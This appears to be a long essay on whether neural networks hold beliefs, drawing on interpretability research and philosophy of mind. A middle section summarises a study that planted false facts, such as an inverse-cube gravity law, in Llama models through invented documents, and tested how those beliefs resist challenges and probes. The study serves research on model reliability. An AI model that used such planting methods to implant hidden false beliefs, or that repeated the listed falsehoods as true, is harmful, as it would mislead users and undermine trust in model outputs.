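*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with the same architecture. Each network takes in a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces a picture. This picture shows the network's output for every input, which makes a complete black-box test possible. Both networks draw the same skull, whose left and right halves are almost mirror images.

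The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from 15 variations. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into regular layers without changing its outputs. They then gave a copy new random weights and trained it by stochastic gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks produce pictures that look identical.

The researchers asked whether each network "knows" that the skull is symmetric, meaning that it draws both halves from the same information instead of computing them separately. They displayed each unit's activity as an image. In the bred network, symmetric patterns appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the patterns formed an irregular patchwork that became symmetric only in the final layer. Kumar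 and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation.

A much smaller network illustrates the difference. Suppose its first two units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), which are a pixel's distances to the right and left of the centre. Two more units, u and v, each take a weighted sum of these distances, and the pixel's brightness is a weighted sum of u and v. In one version, u is the sum of both distances and the output is 2u. In another, u is the right-hand distance, v is the left-hand distance, and the output is 2u + 2v. Both versions compute 2|x|, so both are perfectly symmetric.

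Suppose further training changes the output's weight on u from 2 to 3. The first version then outputs 3|x|, still symmetric, while the second outputs 3 at x = 1 but 2 at x = −1. The first version holds the belief more firmly, but the belief isn't built in, because changing one of the weights that feed into u would break the symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues tested the skull networks similarly, by varying one weight at a time. In the bred network, some changes opened the mouth or made the skull wink, and most preserved the overall symmetry. In the trained network, almost every change broke the symmetry and distorted the skull. The paper shows only selected examples, but the researchers tried to make them representative and published the full set.

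*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes more generally how two representations can be equivalent on observed data but differ when somebody intervenes to change part of the process. Black-box tests don't change the weights, so they miss this difference even if they cover every input.

### Objections to the skull comparison

Kumar and colleagues argue that how a network draws a picture affects what it can learn next, even when the picture is right. Learning changes the weights, so a network whose picture loses its symmetry after almost any change will find it hard to learn a new face without disturbing the old regularities. This is plausible, but the experiment with single weights supports it only indirectly, because it shows what happens near the current weights. Training might still find a series of changes that preserves the regularities.

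The patchwork might also result from looking at one unit at a time, since a network can spread a tidy pattern over many units without any single unit showing it. To check, the researchers recombined the units' activity using a standard statistical method, and moved the weights in random directions instead of one by one. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the bred one still changed in meaningful ways. The test with random directions is better evidence because it doesn't depend on which units the researchers chose to look at.

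A third possibility is that the trained network had too little data. Training on one skull does little to make a network treat the two halves alike, but training on millions of different skulls might. Kumar and colleagues accept that this could happen and suggest it as a future experiment. They also give an example from language models, in which GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts but failed with chickens, ducks and geese in all three. GPT-4 handled every category, but correct answers alone don't show whether it has one method for adding up objects or several that all work.

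The comparison also doesn't show that gradient descent is the cause. The bred network grew gradually from simpler ones, and symmetry appeared in its ancestors long before the skull did. In an earlier experiment, researchers used the same kind of evolutionary method to try to reproduce finished Picbreeder pictures, and the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. Aiming at a fixed target may therefore matter more than the training method. Kumar and colleagues analysed only three pictures in depth, so it is unclear how far any of this applies to large networks.

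### Planting false facts in a language model

A tester can also measure how firmly a language model holds a belief by arguing with it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. They then measured what they call belief depth, which covers whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, keeps believing it under challenge, and represents it internally as it does true facts. Because they planted the facts themselves, they could compare each altered model with the original.

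The facts had four levels of plausibility.

| Level | Example of a false fact | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
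| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers compared three ways of planting a fact. The first was prompting, which placed persuasive instructions before the conversation. Another language model wrote 20 sets of these instructions, and the researchers used the most effective one. The second, AlphaEdit, changes the weights directly to replace one association with another, for example linking cakes to a baking temperature of 450°F instead of 350°F. The third was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the fact was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The invented documents contained about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

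To test whether a model used the false baking temperature, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial kitchens, and roughly estimate a bakery's equipment costs. The safety question didn't mention the temperature. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses.

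Prompted and document-trained models used most of the false facts in all three kinds of task, although they used the egregious ones less in practical tasks. Models with directly edited weights mostly failed to use them. One false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices based on Fibonacci numbers. When asked to improve a trading program, both the prompted model and the document-trained one added this effect to the program.

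The original model, used as a control, often agreed with the false facts about events after its training data ended, because many of them were plausible. When it did, the modified model's agreement alone is weak evidence that the planting worked.

### Keeping a belief under challenge

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models in three ways. They told a model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the planted fact. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

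The prompted models often gave up their false facts, while the document-trained models kept most of theirs. The main exceptions were the egregious facts. One false fact was that Kansas voters had passed a constitutional amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, by 52 per cent to 48. After the warning about false training, the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment, but the document-trained model repeated the false result. In debates, document-trained models often tried to persuade their opponent.

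A narrow test of use would therefore have found little difference between the prompted and document-trained models, but a wider test distinguished them without examining their weights or internal activity. Similarly, in another experiment, the researchers trained some models on paraphrases of a single account of the false fact and others on many different kinds of document. Variety made little difference when the models were asked about the fact directly, but it greatly increased how often they used the fact to answer indirect questions.

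Wider tests also help separate belief from pretence. When the researchers told the original model to pretend that a fact was true, it did well on direct questions but much worse when also asked to scrutinise its reasoning. They then created situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle facts and facts about earlier events, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the document-trained model did.

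Giving a model more time to reason had little effect on its belief in planted facts. Slocum and colleagues planted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens did not consistently reduce its belief, and the model changed its position partway through in at most about 10 per cent of cases. They suggest that its training may not have taught it to question established beliefs. A model trained differently might question them more.

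The effect of a simulated web search is harder to interpret. It seems to reflect how much search results sway models in general, not a special weakness of planted beliefs. When the search returned a detailed account of the truth, the document-trained models became much less likely to give the false answer. But when it returned the false account, it shifted the original model toward the false answer by a similar amount for most kinds of fact, even though that model had learned the truth.

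### When the verdict depends on the question

An inverse cube law would mean that doubling the distance between two objects cuts the gravitational force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The model trained on documents containing this law used it to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. A tester who used only one of these tasks would conclude either that the model believed the law or that it didn't, depending on the task.

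The model may have kept its old knowledge of gravity alongside the new and used one or the other depending on the request. Or a request to find errors may have made it more likely to reject whatever it read. A tester could check the second explanation by asking the model to find the errors in a text that states the correct law. If it rejected the correct law too, the request would explain much of the result. The request clearly has some effect, because models were sometimes better at spotting a planted falsehood when the researchers attributed the text to another model.

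A single degree of belief, like the one Smolin and Wilder inferred from many answers, could explain both responses if the model had to be much surer of a law to defend it than to calculate with it. But this model calculates with the false law and rejects it on inspection, and reporting both results is more informative than averaging them into one figure, which would hide a difference that anyone relying on the model needs to know about.

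### What probes add

A probe is a small classifier whose input is a network's internal activity. As a language model reads a statement, each layer produces a list of numbers h. The probe computes σ(w · h + c), and training adjusts w and c until the result is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The probe can then classify new statements without using the model's answers.

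Slocum and colleagues trained such probes on 200 general-knowledge questions. They applied the probes to pairs of statements, one true and the other matching a planted fact, and counted how often a probe classified the true statement as false and the planted one as true. This happened often in both prompted and document-trained models, except with the egregious facts. The probes therefore missed a difference between the two kinds of model that the behavioural challenges had revealed. If the persuasive instructions were still in place when the probes read the prompted models' activity, the probes may have detected what those models were treating as true in that conversation.

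A second, stricter experiment looked for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and true statements. The researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not planted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. When the facts were planted through document training, the probes detected most of the false ones, but missed all those about events after the original training data and three of the five about earlier events. Some false facts that survived the behavioural challenges could therefore still be distinguished from true ones inside the model.

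That trace doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved the facts, because a probe may detect something that merely accompanies truth. If the true statements in its training set are mostly familiar and the false ones mostly odd, a probe can tell them apart by familiarity. Slocum and colleagues found signs of this in their probe, which relied partly on activity associated with hypothetical situations and with how normal a text seemed. The invented documents also used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages did.

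The researchers' main check on whether the probes detected only invented documents was to plant true facts through the same kind of training. A probe that relied on signs of this training would wrongly classify those facts as false. The probes had to classify them correctly, along with true statements on topics they had not seen. When the researchers removed the planted true facts from the probes' training data, the probes caught more of the false facts about earlier events, which suggests that they had started to use signs of artificial training. The control therefore ruled out the explanation that the probes detected only invented documents. But documents about false facts may still express more surprise than documents about true ones, and the probes may be detecting that difference. To rule this out, a tester would need surprising truths and unsurprising falsehoods.

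These probes could also miss a real difference, because they use only a weighted sum of the numbers in h and the difference might depend on a more complicated combination.

Another approach, which Hänni describes in a LessWrong post, doesn't need labelled examples. It searches the model's internal activity for a quantity that follows the same rules as truth. For instance, if the quantity is high for a statement, it should be low for the statement's negation. This resembles an output condition, but applies to internal activity. Hänni reports that an earlier method of this kind, by Burns and colleagues (2022), found a quantity that correlated well with truth.

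But other quantities can obey the same rules. For example, if a text's author would agree with a statement, they would disagree with its negation, so a search for truth might instead find what the author would agree with. Hänni recognises this problem and suggests adding more rules and restricting the search to features that the model uses. A tester could check whether the model uses a feature by changing it inside the model and seeing whether the model's answers and actions change accordingly.

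## Whether passing the test amounts to believing

Suppose a sibling network passes every test so far. Swapping two photographs never changes its score, it recognises siblings from separate photographs, and it can tell a parent from a child. The network then counts as believing that siblinghood is symmetric, but only because the black-box definition defines belief as a pattern of outputs. Whether it believes this in the way a person does depends on what a belief is, which philosophers disagree about. Dispositionalists identify a belief with tendencies to act, think and feel in certain ways. Interpretationists say that a system has whatever beliefs best make sense of its behaviour, and representationalists say that a believer must have something inside it that stands for the proposition.

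### Belief as a set of tendencies

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle described believing that the ice is dangerously thin as tending to skate warily, warn other skaters, object when anyone calls the ice safe, and imagine accidents. He didn't think the belief was a hidden cause of these tendencies.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel defends a descendant of this view. In his example, believing that plaid dungarees are hideous includes dispositions to behave in certain ways (refusing to wear them), to have certain conscious experiences (revulsion at the sight of them) and to enter other mental states (a lower opinion of the taste of a friend who buys a pair). Any brain or mechanism that reliably supports this pattern is sufficient for the belief, just as a person can be an extravert whatever neural structure is responsible.

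He asks us to imagine using "belief" only for people with the usual internal architecture, and "schmelief" for people who show the same pattern but have a different architecture. We would soon want a third word for what the two groups have in common, and it would be more useful than the other two. The same argument applies to the network that learned its symmetry and the one that has it built in, because someone who only wants to know how the networks will score faces needs a word that covers both.

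However, the sibling network fits very little of the pattern. A person who believes that siblinghood is symmetric will say so if asked, correct a child who denies it, and be puzzled by a form that lists Ann as Ben's sibling but not Ben as Ann's. The network only produces equal numbers. Schwitzgebel treats partial matches as in-between cases of believing, and thinks a system without conscious experience could be a borderline believer at best. For AI systems he suggests the term "belief*", which drops the requirement of consciousness. A language model that affirms the symmetry, answers questions about particular people accordingly and uses it to complete family trees could reasonably be said to have belief*. The sibling network would have only a small part of what belief* requires.

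Other dispositionalists leave out conscious experience. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, on which believing P means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. This requires the network to have desires, and the nearest candidate is a low training loss. If siblinghood is symmetric, the correct label is the same in both orders, so equal scores give a lower total loss than unequal scores with the same average. For two siblings, scores of 1 in one order and 0 in the other give a total cross-entropy loss of 1.006, which falls to 0.948 if both scores are 0.5. For two strangers, the same change lowers the loss from 2.006 to 1.948.

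The network therefore scores pairs as if it wanted a low loss and believed in the symmetry. But the training procedure lowered the loss, and the finished network computes the same scores whatever their consequences, so it is hard to credit the network with wanting anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that theories like Stalnaker's might allow beliefs even in a simple program trained by trial and error, provided that it responds to changes around it in ways that promote its goal, which the sibling network doesn't do.

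*Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) gives a more generous account. It attributes "predictive beliefs" to systems that estimate whether someone will repay a loan or commit another crime, because these systems are disposed to reason and act consistently with their estimates, for instance by refusing someone a credit card. The sibling network's probability of 0.73 for Ann and Ben would be a belief of this kind if the network were part of a system that acted on it, though the belief would be about those two people, not siblinghood in general. Ma and Valton also say their argument would lose little if they spoke of "belief-like states" instead.

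### Belief as the best interpretation

Smolin and Wilder drew on interpretationism, the view of Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) note in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that very simple creatures could have beliefs on this view, because it doesn't require a believer to be conscious or intelligent.

The danger is that everything would count as having beliefs, since we can explain even a thermometer's reading by saying that it believes the room is warm. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report Dennett's answer, which is that attributing beliefs to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. The sibling network does badly by this standard. We can predict that swapping the photographs won't change the score by saying that the network believes siblinghood is symmetric, but we can predict exactly the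 same thing from the equation s(x, y) = s(y, x).

Attributing a belief is more useful when it connects different kinds of behaviour, as in Smolin and Wilder's study, where one number predicted a model's answers to 16 prompts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give another example from a simulated town of language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with stored memories and plans. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their suggestions into its plans. The goal connects conversations from that day that would otherwise have had little in common.

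Davidson's version is even less favourable to the sibling network, because he thought beliefs come only in large, mostly coherent systems. Someone who believes that siblinghood is symmetric also has beliefs about people, parents and birth. A network with a single output has no such system. Outputs for parents, ages and names would help, though it is unclear how many the network would need.

### Belief as an internal representation

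Jerry Fodor, the best-known representationalist, held that believing P means having an internal representation that means P and plays the right role in one's thinking. This is probably the majority view among philosophers of mind. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes such a representation as a state that carries information, has content that can be true or false, and affects what the system does.

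Representationalism implies that neither sibling network believes siblinghood is symmetric. In the network that learned the symmetry, it consists of many pairs of equal weights, and no part of the network represents the proposition that those weights are equal or that siblinghood is symmetric. In the network with built-in symmetry, U + Uᵀ is just a step in the calculation. Representationalists often allow people implicit beliefs that follow obviously from explicit ones, but neither network has an explicit belief from which the symmetry would follow.

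Dennett raised a similar case in 1978, in which a designer said that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program stated this. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor replied that the rules a program follows may be implicit in how it runs, but the program must explicitly represent the data it reasons about. On his view, the symmetry would be like one of the network's rules rather than one of its beliefs.

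Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turn the representational approach into four practical requirements for language models.

| Standard | What a belief-like representation must do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer |
| Coherence | Roughly obey logic and probability, and treat sentences with the same meaning alike |
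| Uniformity | Work in the same way across different subjects |
| Use | Help determine the model's output in the way a belief would |

They accept that, on many theories, belief requires no internal representation, but they look inside the model for a practical reason. A researcher can learn how confident a person is by offering a bet for real money. A language model can't receive the money and may not care about it, but someone with access to the model can read and change every number in it. They wrote before much of the evidence on models' bets and decisions appeared, so their doubts about behavioural evidence may now be too strong.

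Herrmann and Levinstein also show why no single standard is enough. Accuracy alone is too weak. Probes from an earlier method classified statements of common facts as true or false with over 80 per cent accuracy, but this fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence alone is also too weak because, as Hänni recognised, quantities other than truth can obey the same rules.

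Under Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" must get the same degree of belief, because they describe the same situation. The same is true of "Ann is Ben's sibling" and "Ben is Ann's sibling", so a network that scores them differently has no single opinion about whether Ann and Ben are siblings. Passing the swap test would then show that the network's judgments about pairs are coherent enough to be candidates for belief, but not that it also believes siblinghood is symmetric. I think this is the most natural description of the small network.

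Friedman and Duede object that a representation could meet all four standards and still not be a belief. They borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it for a practical purpose. An immigration officer may treat two applicants as unrelated until their papers arrive, without believing that they are. A belief should change with the evidence but not with the stakes, whereas acceptance can change with both. A probe trained on sentences labelled true or false can't distinguish belief from acceptance, because the stakes don't vary across its training examples. Friedman and Duede therefore recommend studying behaviour across many situations before interpreting a model's internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act.

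### Block's look-up table

Ned Block's paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known argument against defining mental states by behaviour alone. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a limited length. After each remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and gives its next line. The machine would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not only on what the behaviour is or would be.

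Block wrote about intelligence, but his argument also applies to belief. The small network with A₁₂ = A₂₁ = 2 and b = −1 takes pairs of two-pixel, black-and-white images. There are only four such images, so someone could run the network on all 16 ordered pairs, write the scores in a table and discard the network. The table would give the same score as the network for every possible input, so by the black-box definition it would believe in the symmetry.

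The network and the table still differ in why their scores match. The four images form six pairs. In the network, the single equality A₁₂ = A₂₁ guarantees that every pair has the same score in both orders. In the table, the six matches are separate, and changing one entry would break one match without affecting the other five. Anyone who thinks a belief should explain why the scores match will say that the table has no such belief.

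One reply is to accept that the table believes. Schwitzgebel points out that behaviourists and interpretationists must say the same of an entity made of solid balsa wood, if it would always act and react exactly like a believer. Such an entity is presumably physically impossible, but it is conceivable, which is enough to test a definition of belief. The example counts against the definition for anyone who finds this conclusion absurd.

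Another reply is that the machine's remarks reflect the intelligence of the people who filled in its table, because they had to decide which conversations were sensible. Block agreed, and took this as a reason to deny that the machine itself was intelligent. The sibling table likewise contains only answers that the network had already computed.

A reply based on the table's size is more useful to a tester. If each pixel can take 256 brightness values, the number of possible pairs of 224-by-224-pixel photographs has 241,672 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits, so nobody could build a table with an entry for every pair. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber similarly argued that a long enough conversation can be good evidence of intelligence, because no machine that fits in the universe could store all the answers.

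The limit is much tighter for an actual network. With photographs of 64 by 64 pixels and 32 bits per weight, the small network's weights hold about 537 million bits. A collection of 100,000 faces gives about five billion pairs, so the network can't store a separate yes or no for each. If its answers are correct for all of them, it must be using something that many pairs have in common. But that could be shared lighting in the photographs, as the same-photograph study found, so the network's size doesn't show which proposition it has learned.

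Block's argument therefore challenges only the claim that passing the test is all there is to believing. The black-box test can still provide evidence about networks that somebody can build.

### Chalmers's broader kind of attitude

In ordinary psychology, a propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes a research programme for explaining AI systems in terms of these attitudes. Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and either might be a goal, a prediction or a supposition.

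Chalmers compares the problem of identifying an AI system's beliefs with an older problem about people. Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out someone's beliefs from their behaviour, and David Lewis asked how to do it from all the physical facts about the person. Chalmers's version for AI starts from a system's structure, weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. The black-box test uses only behaviour, as in Davidson's version, and finding out where the symmetry comes from requires the extra facts that Chalmers allows.

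Chalmers also separates lasting attitudes from active ones. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep, and actively judges it when the question comes up. In a neural network, Chalmers places lasting attitudes in the weights and active ones in the activity. The sibling network's opinion of Ann and Ben is active while it processes their photographs. If its learned symmetry is an attitude at all, it is a lasting one that never becomes active, because the network never considers the general question. The built-in symmetry is part of the network's structure, so it fits neither category.

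Chalmers hopes researchers will eventually build a system that logs another system's thoughts as they occur. For the sibling network, an entry might read "Judgment, probability 0.73: these two are siblings". The symmetry would never appear in a log of active judgments, however many photographs the network processed. Someone would have to notice it by comparing entries, as the black-box test does.

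Theories of what determines a state's content usually rely on information, use or both. A state carries information about cats if it occurs when cats are present, and its use is its effect on later processing and behaviour. Siblinghood is always symmetric, so no state of the network can be present when it is symmetric and absent when it isn't. That leaves use to determine whether a state has the content that siblinghood is symmetric. Chalmers similarly says that information works less well for abstract concepts such as addition.

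One way to avoid the word "belief" is to use Chalmers's broader class of "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can have them, since it represents the current temperature and acts to reach a set temperature. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he similarly attributes "quasi-beliefs" to language models without deciding whether they have real beliefs. The sibling network could probably have a generalized attitude to the claim that Ann and Ben are siblings. Whether it has one to the symmetry of the sibling relation still depends on whether a network built to treat both orders of the names alike thereby represents that they are alike.

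Chalmers thinks there are several notions close to belief, and that disputes over which is the real one are at least partly verbal. That is plausible for some of the disagreement here, since Schwitzgebel and Fodor could agree on every fact about the sibling network and still describe it differently. But the choice of notion affects what a tester should do next, because a representationalist has a reason to look inside a network that has already passed every behavioural test.

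### Acceptance and propositions that can't be false

Ward and colleagues proposed a behavioural definition that avoids most of these disputes. Under this definition, as restated in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026), an agent accepts a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would act differently if it had observed it to be false. If the agent would act the same either way, its behaviour doesn't reveal whether it accepts the proposition. Unlike Bratman's notion of acceptance, this definition doesn't distinguish belief from acting on something for a practical purpose.

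The definition works well for individual facts. Suppose a program that issues family visas grants one to Ann based on photographs. It would also grant the visa if given a birth certificate confirming that she is Ben's sibling, and would refuse if the certificate showed that she isn't. The program therefore accepts that Ann is Ben's sibling.

It is much less clear how to apply the definition to the claim that siblinghood is symmetric. One certificate may list Ann as Ben's sibling and another may state that Ben isn't Ann's, but this would only show that one certificate is wrong. The symmetry follows from what "sibling" means, so nobody can observe a counterexample.

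According to the standard theory of counterfactuals, developed by Lewis and Stalnaker, every statement about what would happen in an impossible situation is true. Siblinghood cannot be asymmetric, so it is true both that an agent would act differently if it observed siblinghood to be asymmetric and that it would act the same. Every agent therefore meets both the second half of the definition and the condition under which its behaviour reveals nothing.

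Stalnaker's account of belief has a related problem. It ties believing P to acting in ways that would satisfy one's desires in a world where P and one's other beliefs are true. If P is a necessary truth, it is true in every world, so it adds nothing to what one's other beliefs already require. It is then hard to see how anyone could fail to believe P. Even the constant network would believe in the symmetry, if it could have beliefs at all.

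An experimenter could try replacing the impossible observation with a statement, by having a language model read "siblinghood is not symmetric" and then answer questions about Ann and Ben. But a model with a firm grasp of the concept should ignore the statement and answer as before, in which case its belief can't be identified under the definition. A model that normally treats siblinghood as symmetric but follows whatever it reads would count as accepting the proposition, even though its belief is less secure.

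It makes more sense to change the proposition. How people use the word "sibling" is contingent, and the people labelling a dataset might have used it to mean "older sibling". "The label is always the same in both orders" would then be false, and anyone could see this from the labels. Stalnaker similarly suggested that people who seem ignorant of a necessary truth are often ignorant of what a sentence means. But new labels affect the sibling network only during further training, so the contradictory labels described earlier show how a network learns, not what the finished network accepts.

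The problem affects only some general propositions. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged in empty space, but not always in an electric field. An experimenter can therefore observe a case where orientation matters, give a program that observation, and check whether its predictions change. Ward and colleagues' definition applies to the belief that rotation leaves energy unchanged, but as it stands it doesn't apply to the symmetry of siblinghood or to a + b = b + a.

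The black-box definition avoids the difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to observe a false proposition. A network's two scores can easily differ even though siblinghood is necessarily symmetric.

### Following a rule and believing a proposition

The two logic programs in the blog post behind the sibling example show more exactly how following a rule can differ from believing something. One program stores two statements:

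sibling(Jack, Jill)

sibling(x, y) → sibling(y, x)

The arrow means "if … then", and x and y can be any two people. The other program stores only that Jack is Jill's sibling, but it has an extra inference rule that lets it derive sibling(y, x) from sibling(x, y). Both programs can conclude that Jill is Jack's sibling.

The post's definition of belief for such programs requires more than this. For any two names, the program has to be able to prove the conditional "if the first is the second's sibling, then the second is the first's". The program with the stored axiom can do it in one step, by putting in the names. The program with the special rule needs a longer proof:

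1. Assume sibling(Ann, Ben).
2. Apply the rule to get sibling(Ben, Ann).
3. Drop the assumption and conclude sibling(Ann, Ben) → sibling(Ben, Ann).

Step 3 is called discharging the assumption. The conclusion now states only what would follow if Ann and Ben were siblings. But step 2 applied the rule to an assumption, so if the rule works only on statements the program has already established, the proof stops at step 1.

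The program can't prove the conditional any other way. Under the restricted rule, everything it can prove follows from the two facts that Jack and Jill are each other's siblings. Those facts could both be true even if the word "sibling" also applied to Ann and Ben in that order but not to Ben and Ann. The conditional would then be false, so it doesn't follow from the facts. By the post's definition, this program doesn't believe that siblinghood is symmetric, even though it reverses every sibling fact it is given.

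Logicians restrict some rules in this way to avoid false conclusions. In modal logic, the logic of necessity, anyone who has proved P without assumptions may conclude that P is necessary. If the rule also applied to assumptions, the same three steps would prove that whatever is true is necessarily true.

With the unrestricted rule, both programs can prove the same statements, including the general statement of symmetry for all x and y. They differ only in how they store the symmetry and how someone could remove it. With the restricted rule, they also differ in what they can prove. If both are told that Ben is not Ann's sibling, the program with the axiom can conclude that Ann is not Ben's sibling, but the program with the restricted rule can't.

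The sibling network is more like the program with the restricted rule. It treats (x, y) and (y, x) alike whenever someone gives it photographs, but it can't assume that two people are siblings and work out what follows. A language model can reason from an assumption, so it is useful to ask it "If Ann were Ben's sibling, would Ben be Ann's?" as well as questions about people whose relationships it already knows.

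### Why not every rule can be an axiom

A program's beliefs can't all be made readable by writing down every rule as an axiom. Lewis Carroll showed why in his 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles adds another premise linking all three to the conclusion, and the process never ends.

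The program with the stored axiom has the same problem. It stores sibling(Ann, Ben) and sibling(Ann, Ben) → sibling(Ben, Ann), but it cannot derive sibling(Ben, Ann) from them unless something in the program applies modus ponens, the rule that from P and "if P then Q" one may infer Q. Storing modus ponens as a third statement would not help, because the program would still have nothing that acts on the statements it stores.

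Every system that reasons must therefore follow at least one rule that isn't among its premises. This includes a neural network, whose weights do nothing until a fixed procedure multiplies and adds them. Carroll's argument shows that believing modus ponens to be valid isn't the same as being able to infer Q, since the Tortoise could sincerely hold that belief and still not make the inference. It doesn't show that nobody holds the belief, or that any particular proposition has to be a rule. The symmetry, for example, can be stored as a premise or as a rule.

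### Wittgenstein's hinges

The post's distinction between learned and built-in beliefs comes from *On Certainty*, notes that Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote at the end of his life in response to the philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore had claimed to know for certain that he had hands and that the earth had existed long before his birth. Wittgenstein agreed that these things were beyond doubt but thought it misleading to say that Moore knew them, because evidence should be more certain than what it supports and Moore had nothing more certain to offer.

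Wittgenstein proposed instead that such certainties make it possible to check other things. A historian who dates a letter takes for granted that the earth existed a hundred years ago. If she doubted that, no document could settle the date, because every document would be in doubt too. Wittgenstein compared these certainties to the hinges of a door: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put."

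In the post, hinges correspond to a neural network's architecture and ordinary beliefs to its weights. In a logical program, the counterparts are the rules of inference and the stored facts. The post's example is a map that shows that Manchester is north of Portsmouth and also, in a sense, that England is roughly flat. The mapmaker could have drawn the cities elsewhere, but no drawing on a flat sheet could have shown England as anything but flat. The comparison captures something important, since training adjusts the weights within a fixed architecture.

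One objection is that a proposition is a hinge because of its role in inquiry, not because of where a system stores it. The post lists "Today is not 1943" as a hinge, but people learned that from experience, and in 1943 they were just as certain that it was 1943. Wittgenstein's own examples include the certainty that nobody has ever been to the moon, which people gave up in 1969 without any change in the structure of their brains. He also compared our certainties to a riverbed, which guides the water but can slowly shift, and wrote that the same proposition may be something to test at one time and a rule for testing at another.

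A fact can also work as a hinge while being stored like any other. If a program can delete any fact except the symmetry axiom when it finds a contradiction, the axiom stays fixed while the others change. Conversely, the sibling network's other judgments don't depend on its built-in symmetry, since the network without it can judge siblings well.

A defender of the post could answer that "architecture" means whatever stays fixed during a particular stage of training. Developers of kinship verifiers sometimes keep a trained face encoder's weights fixed while they train the comparison stage. Those weights could change while the encoder was learning to recognise faces but are now fixed, much like the hardened part of the riverbed. This comparison is better, but it still concerns only what can change. Wittgenstein's hinges also determine what counts as evidence for and against other things, and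 a sibling network doesn't weigh evidence about whether siblinghood is symmetric.

The people testing the network take for granted that if Ann is Ben's sibling, Ben is Ann's. When the network scores the two statements differently, they conclude that the network is at fault and don't question the symmetry. The symmetry is therefore a hinge in their practice of testing, an assumption the test relies on and doesn't check, whether or not it is one for the network.

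A different objection is that hinges aren't beliefs at all. Danièle Moyal-Sharrock, in *Understanding Wittgenstein's On Certainty* (2004), argues that they aren't even propositions. She thinks they are ways of acting, which we show when we reach for a cup without wondering whether we have hands. If she is right, the term "hinge belief" is misleading. But the comparison with architecture becomes more apt in one way, because the network with built-in symmetry also treats both orders alike without representing that it does.

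Critics of this reading point out that Wittgenstein calls hinges propositions in the passage that introduces the metaphor. Hinges also seem to have consequences, as propositions do. For example, if the earth has existed for more than a hundred years, it existed fifty years ago. Moyal-Sharrock replies that a sentence can express an ordinary proposition on one occasion and merely put a hinge into words on another. Annalisa Coliva takes the middle position that a hinge is a proposition which works as a rule for judging evidence.

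Duncan Pritchard, in *Epistemic Angst* (2015), accepts that hinge commitments have propositional content but denies that they are beliefs of the kind that can amount to knowledge. Beliefs of that kind respond to reasons, but reasons neither produce nor remove our hinge commitments. By this standard, the built-in symmetry isn't a belief, because no set of labels can alter it. The learned symmetry comes closer to being one, because labels produced it and different labels could remove it. But training would respond the same way to made-up labels, so it is doubtful whether this counts as responding to reasons.
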